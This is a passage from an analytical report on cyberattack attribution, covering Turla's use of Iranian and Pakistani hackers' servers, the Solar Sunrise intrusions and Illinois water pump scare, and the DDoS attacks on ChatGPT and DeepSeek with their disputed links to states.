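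The search for web shells also helped NCSC work out how the two sides were related. A partner would presumably have told Turla where the shells were, but Turla had to look for them. Its stolen lists of victims must have been incomplete or out of date.

The public statements differed on which Iranian hackers Turla had stolen from. CISA's *NSA and NCSC Release Joint Advisory on Turla Group Activity* (2019) identified them as OilRig, citing Symantec. The NCSC more cautiously referred to Iranian groups in general and mentioned OilRig only in connection with Poison Frog.

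### The evidence from one victim

Symantec had described the Poison Frog method in June 2019, four months before the advisory, after following both groups through one organisation's network in the Middle East. According to Symantec's *Waterbug*, OilRig was inside the network by November 2017. On 11 January 2018 a Turla tool appeared on one computer. The next day the same computer downloaded a version of Mimikatz, the free password-stealing program, from a known OilRig server. Turla's tools appeared on two more computers that day without a sign of OilRig's server, and one of these had never had an OilRig infection.

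Symantec attributed the download to Turla because of changes to the downloaded program, Mimikatz, although the obvious explanation was that OilRig had fetched a common tool from its own server. Someone had stripped out almost everything except one password-stealing function. Turla often modified public tools this heavily, while OilRig was not known for it. The program was also disguised with a custom packer (code that compresses or scrambles another program) that Symantec had seen only in Turla's malware. This version of Mimikatz had turned up in just one other attack, on a British educational target in 2017, where a known Turla tool had installed it. The changes were useful evidence here, although analysts had learned almost nothing from shared Mimikatz code in the Olympic case.

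Part of this reasoning soon looked weaker. Symantec considered the packer exclusive to Turla partly because it had also found the packer on an installer for Neuron, which it still believed was Turla's own malware. The NCSC then said that Neuron was very likely Iranian, which meant the installer might be Iranian too. The attribution still held up because the British case and the timing also supported it, and because the NCSC reported that Turla had logged in to Poison Frog panels from its own servers. According to Dark Reading's *Russian Hackers Using Iranian APT's Infrastructure in Widespread Attacks*, the takeover was apparently the first publicly known case of one state's hackers taking control of a rival state's attack infrastructure.

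### Two years inside a Pakistani operation

Storm-0156 is Microsoft's name for a Pakistan-based espionage group that mainly targets Afghanistan and India. Microsoft first saw Turla in the group's control servers in November 2022. Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the American telecoms company Lumen, dates the first access to December 2022. Turla's contact with the servers continued until at least 21 November 2024, about two weeks before the companies published their findings. Black Lotus Labs counted 33 control servers that Turla had entered, but its published lists repeat two addresses, so the number may be 31.

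The discovery began with a routine inquiry into malicious activity against a power company, according to *Sheep Dipped*, a conference talk by Lumen analyst Adamitis (2025). That inquiry led to the Pakistani group's servers. Lumen carries a large amount of internet traffic, so it can see which machines connect to each other even without access to them. It noticed that 11 of the group's servers were communicating with the same three machines, rented from a provider the group had not used before. Microsoft recognised the three as Turla's. No victim could have seen this pattern, because the connections were between the attackers' own machines.

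In Afghanistan, Turla used the Pakistani group's implants to install its own on government computers. Microsoft lists the foreign ministry, the intelligence directorate and consulates abroad among the victims. Black Lotus Labs saw three Afghan networks contact Turla's servers for only a week, while three others stayed in contact for months and sent large amounts of data. Turla had apparently looked through the networks the Pakistani group had compromised and kept the ones it found interesting.

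Turla also seems to have reached the Pakistani hackers' own computers. On 4 May 2023, an internet address in Pakistan was in a remote-desktop session with one of the hackers' control servers for about four and a half hours. For nearly two of those hours, it was also connected to a Turla server. Black Lotus Labs inferred that Turla had infected the computer used for the session. The inference is not certain, because several computers can share one address, but other Pakistani addresses later connected to Turla's servers. If the inference is right, Turla could have taken the group's tools, passwords and previously stolen files.

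Black Lotus Labs suspects that hackers are particularly easy to hack. They cannot safely run modern security software, because it may expose their unpublished tools to its maker. They also routinely delete logs that might have revealed an intruder.

The Pakistani group had used two of the servers Turla entered to manage another server, which controlled Hak5 devices. These are small pieces of hardware that someone has to connect to a computer or network cable, or place near a wireless network. The server controlling them had exchanged a lot of data with an Indian foreign ministry office in Europe and an Indian defence organisation. Nobody has shown that Turla saw this data. If it did, it got the results of an operation that had needed someone on site, without having to send anyone itself.

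Turla behaved differently towards India. Microsoft saw it use a Pakistani implant to install its own malware on only one Indian computer, and Black Lotus Labs saw no such case. Turla instead put its implants on servers where the Pakistani group kept files from Indian military and defence institutions. Microsoft suggested that Moscow might have had political reasons, that different parts of the FSB might cover different regions, or that Microsoft may have missed some activity. Turla could collect Indian defence documents this way without entering the networks they came from, so an investigator who examined only those networks would have found Pakistani malware and no sign of Russia.

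### Fourth-party collection

When one intelligence service gathers what another has stolen, the services call it fourth-party collection. *Der Spiegel* had written about the practice using documents from Edward Snowden, as The Daily Beast recounted. In *Walking in your enemy's shadow* (2017), Guerrero-Saade and Raiu, both then researchers at Kaspersky, explained what it meant for investigators. The Iranian case became public two years later.

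They classify collection by where the information comes from. A service gathers first-party information itself and gets second-party information from allied services. Third-party information comes through organisations such as telecoms and internet companies, whether or not they know it. In fourth-party collection, the service intercepts a foreign service's hacking operations. Collection becomes fifth-party when that foreign service happens to be intercepting someone else's operation.

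Fourth-party collection can be passive or active. In passive collection, an intelligence service with access to internet cables copies stolen files as they travel from the victim to the control server, or from there to the hackers. The service may have to break the files' encryption, but it does not have to touch any of the machines, so outside researchers have almost no chance of noticing. Active collection means breaking into the control server and leaving an implant there, which is riskier because someone may find it. Kaspersky once obtained a copy of a server belonging to a hacking group called NetTraveler and found a backdoor on it. The group already had direct access to its own server and did not need a backdoor, so Guerrero-Saade and Raiu concluded that somebody else had probably installed it.

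Identifying who runs a server therefore does not establish who is reading the data on it. Investigators may be able to identify the operator from rental records, malware and past campaigns, but others may also have access, and several intelligence services may be reading the same files. If one of them is collecting passively, neither the victim nor the server's owner may have any evidence of it.

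Shared machines can also lead researchers to treat two groups as one. In 2016 Kaspersky found attack code from two operations on the same hacked website and concluded that a single group was behind both. It later attributed them to two groups, DarkHotel and ScarCruft, by comparing their methods and victims. DarkHotel had mainly sent infected emails to Chinese targets, while ScarCruft had infected websites and concentrated on South Korea.

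Such overlaps are more likely at valuable targets. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu describe a computer in the Middle East that carried implants from six espionage groups at once, including Turla. A leading AI developer could also attract several intruders, so finding one would not rule out others.

### Stolen, rented or shared access

Turla has also worked through criminals. In March and April 2024 it used Amadey, malware that criminals mostly use to install cryptocurrency miners, to reach computers linked to the Ukrainian military. According to Microsoft, Turla surveyed the infected machines and installed its own backdoors on those of interest, such as machines that connected through Starlink, which Ukrainian front-line units often use. Microsoft could not tell whether Turla had broken into Amadey's control panels or paid for access. A victim who found Amadey could easily have treated it as ordinary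 crime and not investigated further.

In a later case, Turla appeared to be working with Gamaredon, another Russian group, which is known for large, noisy campaigns against Ukraine. The security firm ESET found four Ukrainian machines that both groups had compromised, according to TechSpot. Cooperation is more plausible between two Russian groups than between a Russian group and an Iranian one. But a Turla implant that arrives through another group's malware may look much the same to the victim whether Turla stole the access, bought it or was given it. Investigators who have identified both groups still need separate evidence of how they are connected. Without it, they could mistake a group that Turla hacked for one that helped it.

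### Whether these were false flags

Turla's use of other groups' servers could shift the blame onto those groups, but the evidence that Turla used them for that purpose is fairly weak.

Symantec considered a false flag in the Middle Eastern case, partly because Turla had used such tactics before. It found the idea hard to reconcile with Turla's use, elsewhere on the network, of its own servers and of tools that researchers could trace to it. Someone trying to frame Iran would have had good reason to avoid both. Symantec thought Turla might have used OilRig's server to get into the network, or might have come across the Iranian intrusion while preparing its own and taken the chance to cause confusion.

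There are a few signs of deliberate imitation. At the same victim, Turla installed IntelliAdmin, an administration tool that OilRig was known to use, on computers OilRig had not touched. But IntelliAdmin is a legitimate product, and Turla may simply have found it useful. In the Pakistani case, Turla loaded its malware through the same Windows program as Storm-0156 and gave it a similar file name, which Microsoft thought might be an attempt to pass as the Pakistani group. This is stronger evidence of a false flag, but Turla may have copied the method only because it already worked.

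Researchers disagree somewhat about why Turla used other groups' systems. Microsoft judged that it did so exclusively to support espionage. Black Lotus Labs agreed that the method helps Turla gather information, but stressed that it also shifts blame if anyone discovers the intrusion. These views are compatible if access was the main goal and misdirection a welcome by-product. The Indian documents support this reading, since Turla gained a great deal from them without having to deceive anyone in India. Turla was not short of malware either. *STOCKSTAY Another Day* (Jones, 2026), a Google analysis, described a backdoor that Turla had been developing and using since at least December 2022, when it was also moving into the Pakistani servers.

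Intent matters less to a victim trying to identify the intruder, because borrowed evidence misleads whether or not anyone meant it to. Such evidence is also harder to correct than a forgery like the Rich header, which outsiders could check. Identifying Turla in the Pakistani case depended on a telecoms company's traffic records and Microsoft's knowledge of Turla's servers. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu had warned that technical evidence from a single source might not be enough to identify the real attacker in such cases. They also warned against treating every campaign as a possible false flag. Turla's method is unusual, and Microsoft pointed out that it carries a risk for Turla too, because if the first group carelessly sets off an alarm, investigators may find Turla as well.

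## Solar Sunrise, 1998, and the Illinois water pump, 2011: state attacks that were not

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into computers at American military bases, and Pentagon officials feared that Iraq was responsible. The intruders turned out to be two Californian schoolboys and their Israeli mentor. In November 2011 an intelligence centre in Illinois reported that someone in Russia had hacked a local water district and destroyed a pump. Federal investigators found no evidence of a hack, and the pump had apparently worn out. Turla's victims were misled by another spy group's servers and malware, but these two cases involved no spies and no planted evidence. Officials had a few ambiguous traces, and the political situation suggested a culprit.

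### Break-ins during a confrontation with Iraq

The confrontation began in October 1997, when Iraq expelled the American members of the UN weapons inspection teams. In January 1998 Iraq declared three sites off-limits. By 6 February the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf, according to the National Security Archive (2023), a research group at George Washington University that has published declassified records of the case.

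The first alarm came on Monday 2 February at the Air Force's computer monitoring centre in San Antonio, Texas. According to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*, the analysts there were used to hundreds of suspicious entries a day, but the new ones followed a pattern. They seemed to come from Harvard, and later from educational institutions in Utah and Texas. They also exploited a weakness in Solaris, an operating system that many military sites used. The Air Force alerted the FBI the next day, and they began a joint investigation code-named Solar Sunrise.

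A 1999 briefing for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, describes the intruders' method. They checked whether a server had the weakness, used the weakness to get in, and left a program that gathered data, which they later came back to collect. They concentrated on domain name servers, which translate computer names into network addresses, and obtained many passwords.

By 25 February the FBI knew that the intruders had entered at least 11 military systems. Michael Vatis, who ran the FBI's new centre for protecting infrastructure, told senators in October 1999 that the investigation had covered intrusions into more than 500 military, civilian and private systems. At least 200 of these were unclassified military systems (Vatis, 1999, *NIPC Cyber Threat Assessment*).

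The intruders entered no classified systems, but some of the unclassified ones they entered held pay and personnel records, according to Route Fifty's *FBI suspects two teens in DOD systems attack* (1998). George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told senators that the intruders had reached logistics, administration and accounting systems, which the military needed to manage its forces and send them abroad. An enemy who wanted to slow a deployment to the Gulf would have had good reason to attack these systems.

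The computers were also easy to enter. Military administrators had received a warning in December about the Solaris weakness, but many had not installed the fix. In a press article kept in an FBI (1998) case file, Kevin Poulsen, a former hacker turned columnist, argued that nobody had any reason to break into such dull computers except that they were there. The choice of targets therefore fitted a hostile state and a bored teenager about equally well, and investigators needed other evidence to decide between them.

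### Why officials thought of Iraq

Investigators found that the intruders had used Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways through which Iraq could reach the internet. This seemed to connect the intrusions to the crisis. An internal FBI (1998) memo recorded the Defense Department's "major concerns" about the scale and timing of the intrusions, which were continuing as the United States prepared for major military operations.

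Early in the investigation, John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, warned President Bill Clinton that a real cyber war might be starting and Iraq might be behind it, according to The Irish Times. The suspicion also affected how officials judged the intruders' purpose. The Joint Chiefs' briefing called the pattern "indicative of preparation for a coordinated attack" on the military's information systems, although the intruders had done no known damage.

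Accounts differ on how widely officials believed that Iraq was responsible. Vatis said the timing and the links to Gulf internet providers had "caused many to believe" it was. Hamre told NATO allies in March 1998 that after about a week officials were convinced the intruders were "probably hackers", but could not be sure because part of the trail lay overseas (Kozaryn, 1998, *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*). The briefing for the Joint Chiefs also gave hackers as the most likely explanation. It described a coordinated strategic attack as the worst case, with no intelligence to support it.

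Hamre's version is probably closer to what senior officials thought, since he was one of them and the briefing supports him. If so, they had the right general explanation after about seven days but could not rule out a much more dangerous one for the next two weeks.

A recent exercise may have made them readier to suspect an attack. In Eligible Receiver, held in June 1997, NSA teams used widely available hacking tools to break into the Pentagon's networks. Hamre recalled in Frontline's *John Hamre* (2003) that for the first three days none of the players believed they were under cyber attack. When Solar Sunrise began eight months later, few officials would have wanted to be slow to recognise a real attack.

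### The trail to California

A small company in California noticed the intruders before the Air Force did. In mid-January 1998, Bill Zane, who ran Netdex, an internet provider with 3,000 users in Santa Rosa, found that someone had made clumsy changes to its operating system. He left the holes open so that investigators could watch, and the surveillance lasted six weeks. He and system administrators at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of California, Berkeley, intercepted the intruders' messages. According to Norberg's *How teens tapped into Pentagon*, the intruders had also used Sonic, another Santa Rosa provider, and federal experts spent considerable time at both companies.

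The investigators tracing the intrusions back from the military bases made slower progress. The intruders had passed through machines in the United Arab Emirates, Germany, France, Israel and Taiwan, as well as several in the United States. American law required a court order to trace a connection beyond the nearest internet provider, and investigators sought nine such orders. Meanwhile, they quietly kept the intruders out of new sites and steered them towards sites already breached, where the intruders could download only worthless files.

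The investigation led to Cloverdale, a town of about 5,000 people north of San Francisco, where agents from the FBI, the Air Force and the Navy searched the homes of two boys on 25 February. Their warrant was based partly on data from a court-ordered wiretap. *Items Proposed for Dissemination to the NSC* (Freeh, 1998), a memorandum by the FBI's director, reports that both boys confessed in front of their parents and gave agents information about an accomplice in Israel. According to press reports in the FBI's file, one of the boys was in the middle of an intrusion when the agents arrived.

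Hamre briefed reporters the same day. He called the intrusions "systematic and moderately sophisticated" and said it was too early to tell whether hackers were playing a game. Asked about Iraq, he said officials had seen no evidence of a tie, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1998).

Zane did not think the two boys had acted alone, because he had noticed two ways of working, one much more sophisticated than the other. He guessed that an adult was involved. Harris reported in *Pentagon Hacker* that a man calling himself Analyzer soon claimed responsibility in an online interview and said he had mentored one of the boys. American agents flew to Israel on 14 March, and on 18 March Israeli police arrested Analyzer, an older teenager named Ehud Tenenbaum. Zane was right about the more skilled partner and only slightly wrong about his age. In November a federal judge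 gave the two California boys three years' probation and banned them from using computers without supervision, according to a Reuters report reposted by Frissell (1998).

For 22 days after the Air Force alerted the FBI on 3 February, officials did not know who the intruders were. It took another 21 days to arrest the mentor.

One check, tracing the connections back beyond Emirnet, would have settled the question sooner. An address there showed that the intruders had used a machine in the Emirates, but not where they were sitting. Iraqi traffic used the same provider, but that didn't make this traffic Iraqi. The court orders and the number of countries made the tracing slow, but investigators could have looked for the source in California from the start if they had matched Netdex's intruders with the Air Force's on 3 February. The *Washington Post* reported that Netdex was the first to alert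 the FBI to the hackers, but the published accounts do not establish when the bureau connected the two sets of break-ins.

While the search continued, the Pentagon set up a round-the-clock crisis team, patched vulnerable systems, installed intrusion detection equipment and planned for the loss of parts of its network. All the measures listed in the Joint Chiefs' briefing are defensive, and no published record shows officials considering retaliation against Iraq for the intrusions. Washington was considering air strikes because of the dispute over weapons inspections. Officials said they had no evidence that the intrusions had compromised preparations for those strikes, according to Democracy Now!'s *Hackers Mount Electronic Assault on U.S. Military Computer Systems* (1998). The declassified documents do not show that the intrusions nearly caused a war, although the case is sometimes told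 that way.

### How much the timing was worth

Officials had reason to take the timing seriously. Hamre said that people tried to get into the Pentagon's computers every day, but in early February the break-ins had become more frequent and more systematic. But hobbyists who have found one reliable method will also look systematic, because they use it repeatedly. Freeh's memorandum dates the rise in this kind of intrusion to mid-January, before the Marines left for the Gulf, and the method had been circulating for about a year.

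A rough calculation shows how little the timing could prove. Suppose Iraq would have broken in only during the crisis, while hobbyists were equally likely to do so in any month. By February the crisis had lasted about four months, a third of a year, so a hobbyist's break-in during the previous year had a one-in-three chance of falling within the crisis by coincidence. On these assumptions, the timing triples the odds that the intruder was Iraq rather than a hobbyist. If the odds against Iraq had started at 50 to one, they would now be about 17 to one.

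The result depends heavily on which period the analyst counts. An analyst who counted only the month of the military build-up would multiply the odds by 12 instead of three and end up at about four to one against Iraq. Analysts usually choose the period after seeing the intrusion, so they can easily choose one that makes the coincidence look remarkable.

The same objection applies to the importance given to Emirnet. A trail through half a dozen countries is quite likely to include one that seems significant, and during a crisis with Iraq it was natural to pick out the provider in the Gulf. The trail also included Israel, where Tenenbaum lived, but nothing in the news would have made anyone suspect an Israeli teenager.

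Vatis concluded from Solar Sunrise that investigators should not make assumptions before they have enough facts. The case does not show that officials should have assumed the intruders were teenagers. The Moonlight Maze break-ins came to light the same year, and American officials attributed those to the Russian government.

Hamre still thought in 2003 that the political situation was "an important indication" of whether the country was under attack. He expected a state to use cyber attacks mainly in support of a physical one, so tension with that state would be a warning sign. Such tension is a good reason to watch networks more closely, but it is weaker evidence about a particular intrusion, because hobbyists and criminals are also active during crises. Hamre added that the hardest problem was telling an intentional attack from a system that had broken down, a problem that officials in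 Illinois faced in 2011.

### A failed pump and a login from Russia

The Curran-Gardner Public Water District, near Springfield, Illinois, used a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system to monitor and control its equipment by computer. Jim Mimlitz, whose company had set up the system, was on holiday in Russia in June 2011 when someone from the district called and asked him to check some data. He logged in remotely, and the system recorded his name and a Russian internet address. Nobody at the district knew he was in Russia, according to Chicagoist's *Illinois Water Facility Hacking Story Debunked* (2011).

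Five months later, on 8 November, an employee noticed a problem with the system. According to Popular Science's *Russian Hackers Breach Springfield, Illinois (?) Water Utility and Destroy Pump* (2011), a pump had burned out, reportedly after switching on and off repeatedly. Someone checked the logs and found the Russian address.

On 10 November the Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center, a state body that collects and shares information about threats, issued a report called "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion". It alleged that an intruder using a Russian address had switched the system on and off until the pump failed. Because the login was in Mimlitz's name, the centre assumed someone had stolen his password.

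The main federal team for attacks on industrial control systems, the Department of Homeland Security's ICS-CERT, did not hear of the report until 16 November. It obtained a log file from the state centre, and its first analysis found nothing to support the claim of an intrusion.

By then the report had leaked. The Christian Science Monitor's *Cyberattack on Illinois water utility may confirm Stuxnet warnings* quoted from passages that Joe Weiss, a specialist in industrial control system security, had read to its reporter. An intruder who had Mimlitz's password might have taken it from Mimlitz's company, along with the passwords of the company's other customers. On 18 November Krebs on Security (2011), a news site about computer crime, wrote that the incident appeared to be part of a larger intrusion at an American software provider. But Peter Boogaard, a spokesman for the Department of Homeland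 Security, said there was "no credible corroborated data" indicating a risk to critical infrastructure or a threat to public safety.

At the district's request, ICS-CERT sent a team that interviewed staff, inspected the equipment and collected more logs. ICS-CERT published the result on 23 November, 13 days after the state centre's report. Its *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) states that ICS-CERT and the FBI found no evidence of an intrusion into the control system, a stolen password or malicious activity by the contractor. The two agencies concluded that there had been no malicious or unauthorised traffic from Russia or any other foreign source. ICS-CERT added that the state centre had relied on "raw, unconfirmed data".

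The bulletin did not explain the login. By 25 November the *Washington Post* had reported that a contractor's employee had been travelling in Russia on personal business, according to *Water Utility SCADA 'Attack'* (Ashworth, 2011), a post to a mailing list for network engineers. Mimlitz then gave journalists his own account. The bulletin also gave no cause for the pump damage, because the analysis was still under way. The explanation that the pump had worn out comes from a later *Wired* report, summarised by Chicagoist.

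### The phone call nobody made

Unlike in Solar Sunrise, the address gave the right country, since the person who logged in was in Russia. Analysts wrongly assumed that a connection from Russia was the work of a Russian hacker, even though the name on the account belonged to someone authorized to use it.

They then connected the login with a breakdown five months later. Someone who already suspected pre-positioning could accept a gap that would normally count against a connection, since a saboteur may get in early and wait. Stuxnet had also shown by then that malware could wreck machinery. The analysts still needed evidence that whoever logged in had done something to the pump, and ICS-CERT found none. Schneier on Security's *Hack Against SCADA System* quotes a later account that the state centre had wrongly linked an ordinary failure to an old connection.

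The theory that an intruder had breached the contractor's company depended on the same login. It was a guess about how the password had been stolen, and the theft was itself a guess about the login. Someone who heard about a pump, a stolen password and a compromised supplier might have thought that the three findings supported one another.

The log contained Mimlitz's user name, so investigators could have called and asked him whether he had logged in from Russia in June. "I could have straightened it up with just one phone call," he said, according to Datamation's *Illinois Water Pump Problems Weren't Caused by Russian Hackers* (2011). The Associated Press (2011) reported that he was puzzled that they had not called. If investigators suspected him, they may have hesitated to warn him, but they could have asked the district's staff whether anyone had needed his help that month. Chicagoist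 quotes Mimlitz as saying people assumed he "would never ever have been in Russia".

Even with the call, someone would have had to examine the pump and compare the time of its failure with network activity to find out why it failed. ICS-CERT's team began this work soon after it learned of the report, so the official error lasted less than two weeks.

No customers were affected, and the known federal response consisted of fact-finding and technical help. No account of the case describes officials considering any action against Russia. The damage was mostly to public understanding, since newspapers and websites had already reported that Russian hackers had destroyed an American water pump. ICS-CERT did not normally name organisations that reported incidents to it, but it named the district because the leak had already done so, and readers would have had trouble connecting a correction without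 the name to the original story.

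## ChatGPT, 2023, and DeepSeek, 2025: traffic attacks linked to states on thin evidence

In November 2023 a flood of internet traffic interrupted OpenAI's ChatGPT. In January 2025 a longer series of floods hit DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. Press reports tied the first attack to Russia, and Chinese state media said the second came from the United States. US prosecutors have since charged two Sudanese brothers over the ChatGPT attack. Nobody has publicly identified DeepSeek's attackers, although an Oregon man has admitted running a botnet that reportedly took part.

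In both cases, the attackers mainly flooded the service with outside traffic to make it unusable, which does not let them copy the model's weights. Apart from some password guessing at DeepSeek, there is no public evidence that they tried to get in.

### What the victim's logs record

A denial-of-service attack floods its target with traffic. In a distributed one (DDoS), the traffic comes from many machines at once, so the victim cannot stop it by blocking a single address.

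The machines are often a botnet of hijacked home routers, video recorders and similar devices, whose owners usually notice nothing. A control server sends every device the victim's address and the order to start. The victim's logs therefore show the addresses of the hijacked devices but not the attacker's.

Attackers can also use machines that they have not infected. In a reflection attack, they send short requests to public servers, such as time servers, and forge the return address so that the replies go to the victim. The replies can be much longer than the requests, so the victim can receive far more traffic than the attackers send. Attackers may instead send web requests through proxies, machines that forward other people's traffic. These requests are harder to filter because each one looks like an ordinary visit.

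A flood of traffic can be harder to trace than a data theft because the attacker needs nothing sent back to him, whereas stolen data has to reach the thief by some route that investigators may be able to follow. Counting the sending addresses by country mostly shows where the attacker found insecure or open machines. A large flood can involve thousands of addresses in dozens of countries, which creates far more chances for a misleading coincidence than there were in Solar Sunrise, where the misleading clue was a single Gulf internet provider.

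### A group that wanted the credit

OpenAI reported partial outages on 7 November 2023. A major outage the next morning lasted nearly two hours, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT is down again*. Chief executive Sam Altman at first attributed the trouble to the popularity of features OpenAI had announced that week, according to the newsletter article *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI*. This was reasonable because a rush of customers and a DDoS attack both produce too many requests. Late on 8 November, OpenAI said it had found abnormal traffic that looked like a DDoS attack. *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT suffered DDoS attack*, a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, says service returned to normal on 9 November.

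OpenAI did not name an attacker, but a group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility on Telegram. The group accused OpenAI of "general biasness towards Israel and against Palestine", according to HotHardware's *OpenAI Scrambles To Fix ChatGPT Outage*. It also said it had targeted OpenAI for being an American organisation, according to SoS-VO's *Major ChatGPT Outage Caused by DDoS Attack*.

Several publications linked the attack to Russia. Paganini (2023), in *DDoS attack leads to significant disruption in ChatGPT services*, called Anonymous Sudan a pro-Russia group, and *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI* described the attack as "apparently tied to the Kremlin". CPO Magazine's *OpenAI Attributes ChatGPT Outages to a DDoS Attack* called the attackers a "suspected Russian hacktivist group" in the text but dropped "suspected" from the headline. (Hacktivists hack for a political cause.) These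 are different claims, since a group can support Russia without being Russian, and Russian hackers need not work for the government.

The strongest version of the theory, that Anonymous Sudan was a front for a Russian unit, came from some security experts cited by Bloomberg, according to Insurance Journal's *Sudanese Nationals Accused in ‘Anonymous Sudan’ Cyberattacks* (2024). They had some reason to suspect this. CrowdStrike, which later helped the US Justice Department with the case, said the group first appeared in January 2023 and briefly joined a pro-Russian campaign. The group worked with Killnet, a pro-Russian hacktivist group, posted in Russian as well as Arabic and English, and sometimes used pro-Russian symbols. Its targets were also an odd mixture of political enemies and large technology companies. Russia's GRU had posed as North Korean hackers in the Olympic Destroyer attack,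 so a false Sudanese identity was plausible.

But all of this evidence concerned the group's allies and public image. It fitted a small Sudanese group that wanted powerful allies and a larger audience about as well as it fitted a Russian front. To choose between these explanations, investigators needed evidence about the people running the servers.

### The charges against two brothers

On 16 October 2024, US prosecutors announced charges against Ahmed Salah Yousif Omer, 22, and his brother Alaa, 27. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2024), the FBI acknowledged the reports of a Russian operation in its complaint but said the brothers led the group from Sudan.

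The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) names OpenAI, and four of the 145 "overt acts" it lists, the steps that prosecutors cite to show a conspiracy, concern ChatGPT. Prosecutors allege that Ahmed Omer or another member of the group attacked OpenAI's servers on 7 and 8 November through the group's own server and then boasted about it on Telegram. They also allege an attack in January 2024 on a web address belonging to Grok, xAI's chatbot. OpenAI appears only in the conspiracy charge, which covers both brothers. The three additional charges against Ahmed Omer concern Microsoft, the games company Riot Games and Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital.

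Much of the evidence cited in the indictment was unavailable to outsiders in 2023. Ahmed Omer sent screenshots of the attack server's logs in private messages during attacks. Prosecutors also quote a comment in the software that connected the group's servers, which describes the program as made for "Ahmed's server" and coded with love by "Alaa Sala". A false flag could include such a comment, but together with the private messages and the servers that the US government seized, it is much stronger evidence than the language of a public post.

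The indictment also weakens one of the clues that had pointed to Russia. On 27 January 2023 the group announced, in English and Russian, an attack on Dutch airports. Prosecutors allege that on the same day Ahmed Omer asked another Telegram user whether he ran a channel called Anonymous Russia, sent him the announcement and asked him to share it. Omer seems to have wanted publicity, and he would hardly have needed to ask if one Russian unit had been running both channels.

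CrowdStrike called the indictment strong evidence against the theory that the group was a government front. None of the overt acts describes an order or payment from any government. But the grand jury did not name three other alleged members, including the person who developed SkyNet, one of the group's attack tools. An FBI agent also wrote in an affidavit, quoted by Insurance Journal, that the group "may share ideologies with" Killnet and sometimes appeared to act together with it. The Russian-front theory now looks very unlikely, although an indictment cannot rule out that a Russian official encouraged the group.

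The group may have had a commercial motive as well as a political one. According to KrebsOnSecurity, the FBI described the group's best-known attacks as effectively advertisements for its service, which customers could hire for as little as $150 a day. The timing of a special offer fits this account. On 11 November 2023, three days after the ChatGPT outage, the group advertised its service for $100 a day, $600 a week or $1,700 a month. In June it had demanded $1 million from Microsoft to stop an attack. The political statements may still have been sincere, since prosecutors also allege that the group attacked Israeli rocket-warning apps on 7 October 2023 as the Hamas assault began.

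The group wanted recognition. In one Telegram message it promised to force OpenAI to admit that the outage was a DDoS attack. After an attack on a telecoms company in Chad, according to the indictment, a member posed as a journalist and emailed a firm that monitors internet outages to report that Anonymous Sudan was responsible. The attackers had named themselves at once, so the question was whether the name was genuine.

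A claim of responsibility is weak evidence by itself, because a group can claim an outage that someone else caused. In the ChatGPT case the claim appears to have been true, and the observers who linked the attack to a state were wrong. The US government did not publicly correct them for 11 months. Investigators knew earlier, since the authorities had arrested both brothers in March 2024. CrowdStrike noted that the group then fell silent.

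The brothers were still in custody in October 2024, but the US government would not say where, and they had not been extradited. No extradition or trial appears to have been made public since, so the allegations remain untested in court.

### DeepSeek and the American addresses

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025 and quickly became famous. A week later it limited new registrations, in practice to people with Chinese phone numbers, and said it was responding to large-scale malicious attacks. According to TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks*, the company did not specify the type of attack or who was responsible.

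Most of the public detail comes from XLab, a research laboratory at the Chinese security company Qi An Xin. XLab gave its findings to the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, which reported them in *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025). XLab divided the attacks into phases. It saw many proxy requests to DeepSeek on five days between 3 and 13 January and suspected they were an attack. From 20 to 26 January the attackers used mostly reflection, which is fairly easy to block. On 27 and 28 January the number of attacks surged, and the attackers switched to web requests sent through proxies.

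The first phase is the least certain. XLab only suspected an attack, and requests through proxies can also come from ordinary users. An observer could mistake a chatbot's growing popularity for an attack, the reverse of OpenAI's initial mistake. The next day, an XLab expert gave the paper a different sequence, which began with reflection attacks. The attacks of late January are better established, because DeepSeek confirmed that it was under attack and a second security firm, NSFOCUS, observed several of the floods.

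Someone also began guessing passwords on a large scale at 3 a.m. Beijing time on 28 January. This is the only reported part of the campaign that could have led to an intrusion, and XLab did not report that any guesses succeeded.

On 29 January Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, said that the attack on DeepSeek had originated in the United States, according to The Star's *Cyberattack on DeepSeek, including brute-force assault, started in US*. The account cited a massive wave of password guessing from American addresses. XLab had found that all the addresses used for guessing passwords were American, but this was not true of the rest of the attack traffic. Half of the addresses used for guessing were also exits from virtual private networks (VPNs), which pass customers' traffic through their own servers, so the customers could have been anywhere.

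The figures for the floods were much more mixed:

| Firm | Traffic it measured | Where the addresses were |
|---|---|---|
| XLab | Web requests through proxies, still under way on 29 January | Mostly the US, Singapore, the Netherlands, Germany and China itself |
| XLab | Password guessing, from 28 January | All in the US, half of them VPN exits |
| NSFOCUS | Floods from 20 to 28 January, mostly reflection | US 20%, UK 17%, Australia 9% |

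NSFOCUS's *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025) placed four-fifths of the attack infrastructure outside the United States. Its data include Britain and Australia, which are not among XLab's main countries. XLab lists Singapore, the Netherlands and Germany, none of which is in NSFOCUS's top three. Both firms may be right, because they counted different kinds of machines. NSFOCUS saw mainly reflection attacks, in which the addresses belong to public servers that answered a forged request, while XLab's list describes proxies. The United States probably appears in both lists because it has so many servers, and China's presence in XLab's list is no reason to suspect the Chinese government.

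Attackers can choose which country their traffic appears to come from. In October 2023, according to the Anonymous Sudan indictment, a member of the group emailed someone to ask how many Israeli proxies they had. He wanted to use as many different Israeli addresses as possible for a few hours or days. A victim who counted those addresses could have concluded that the attack came from inside Israel.

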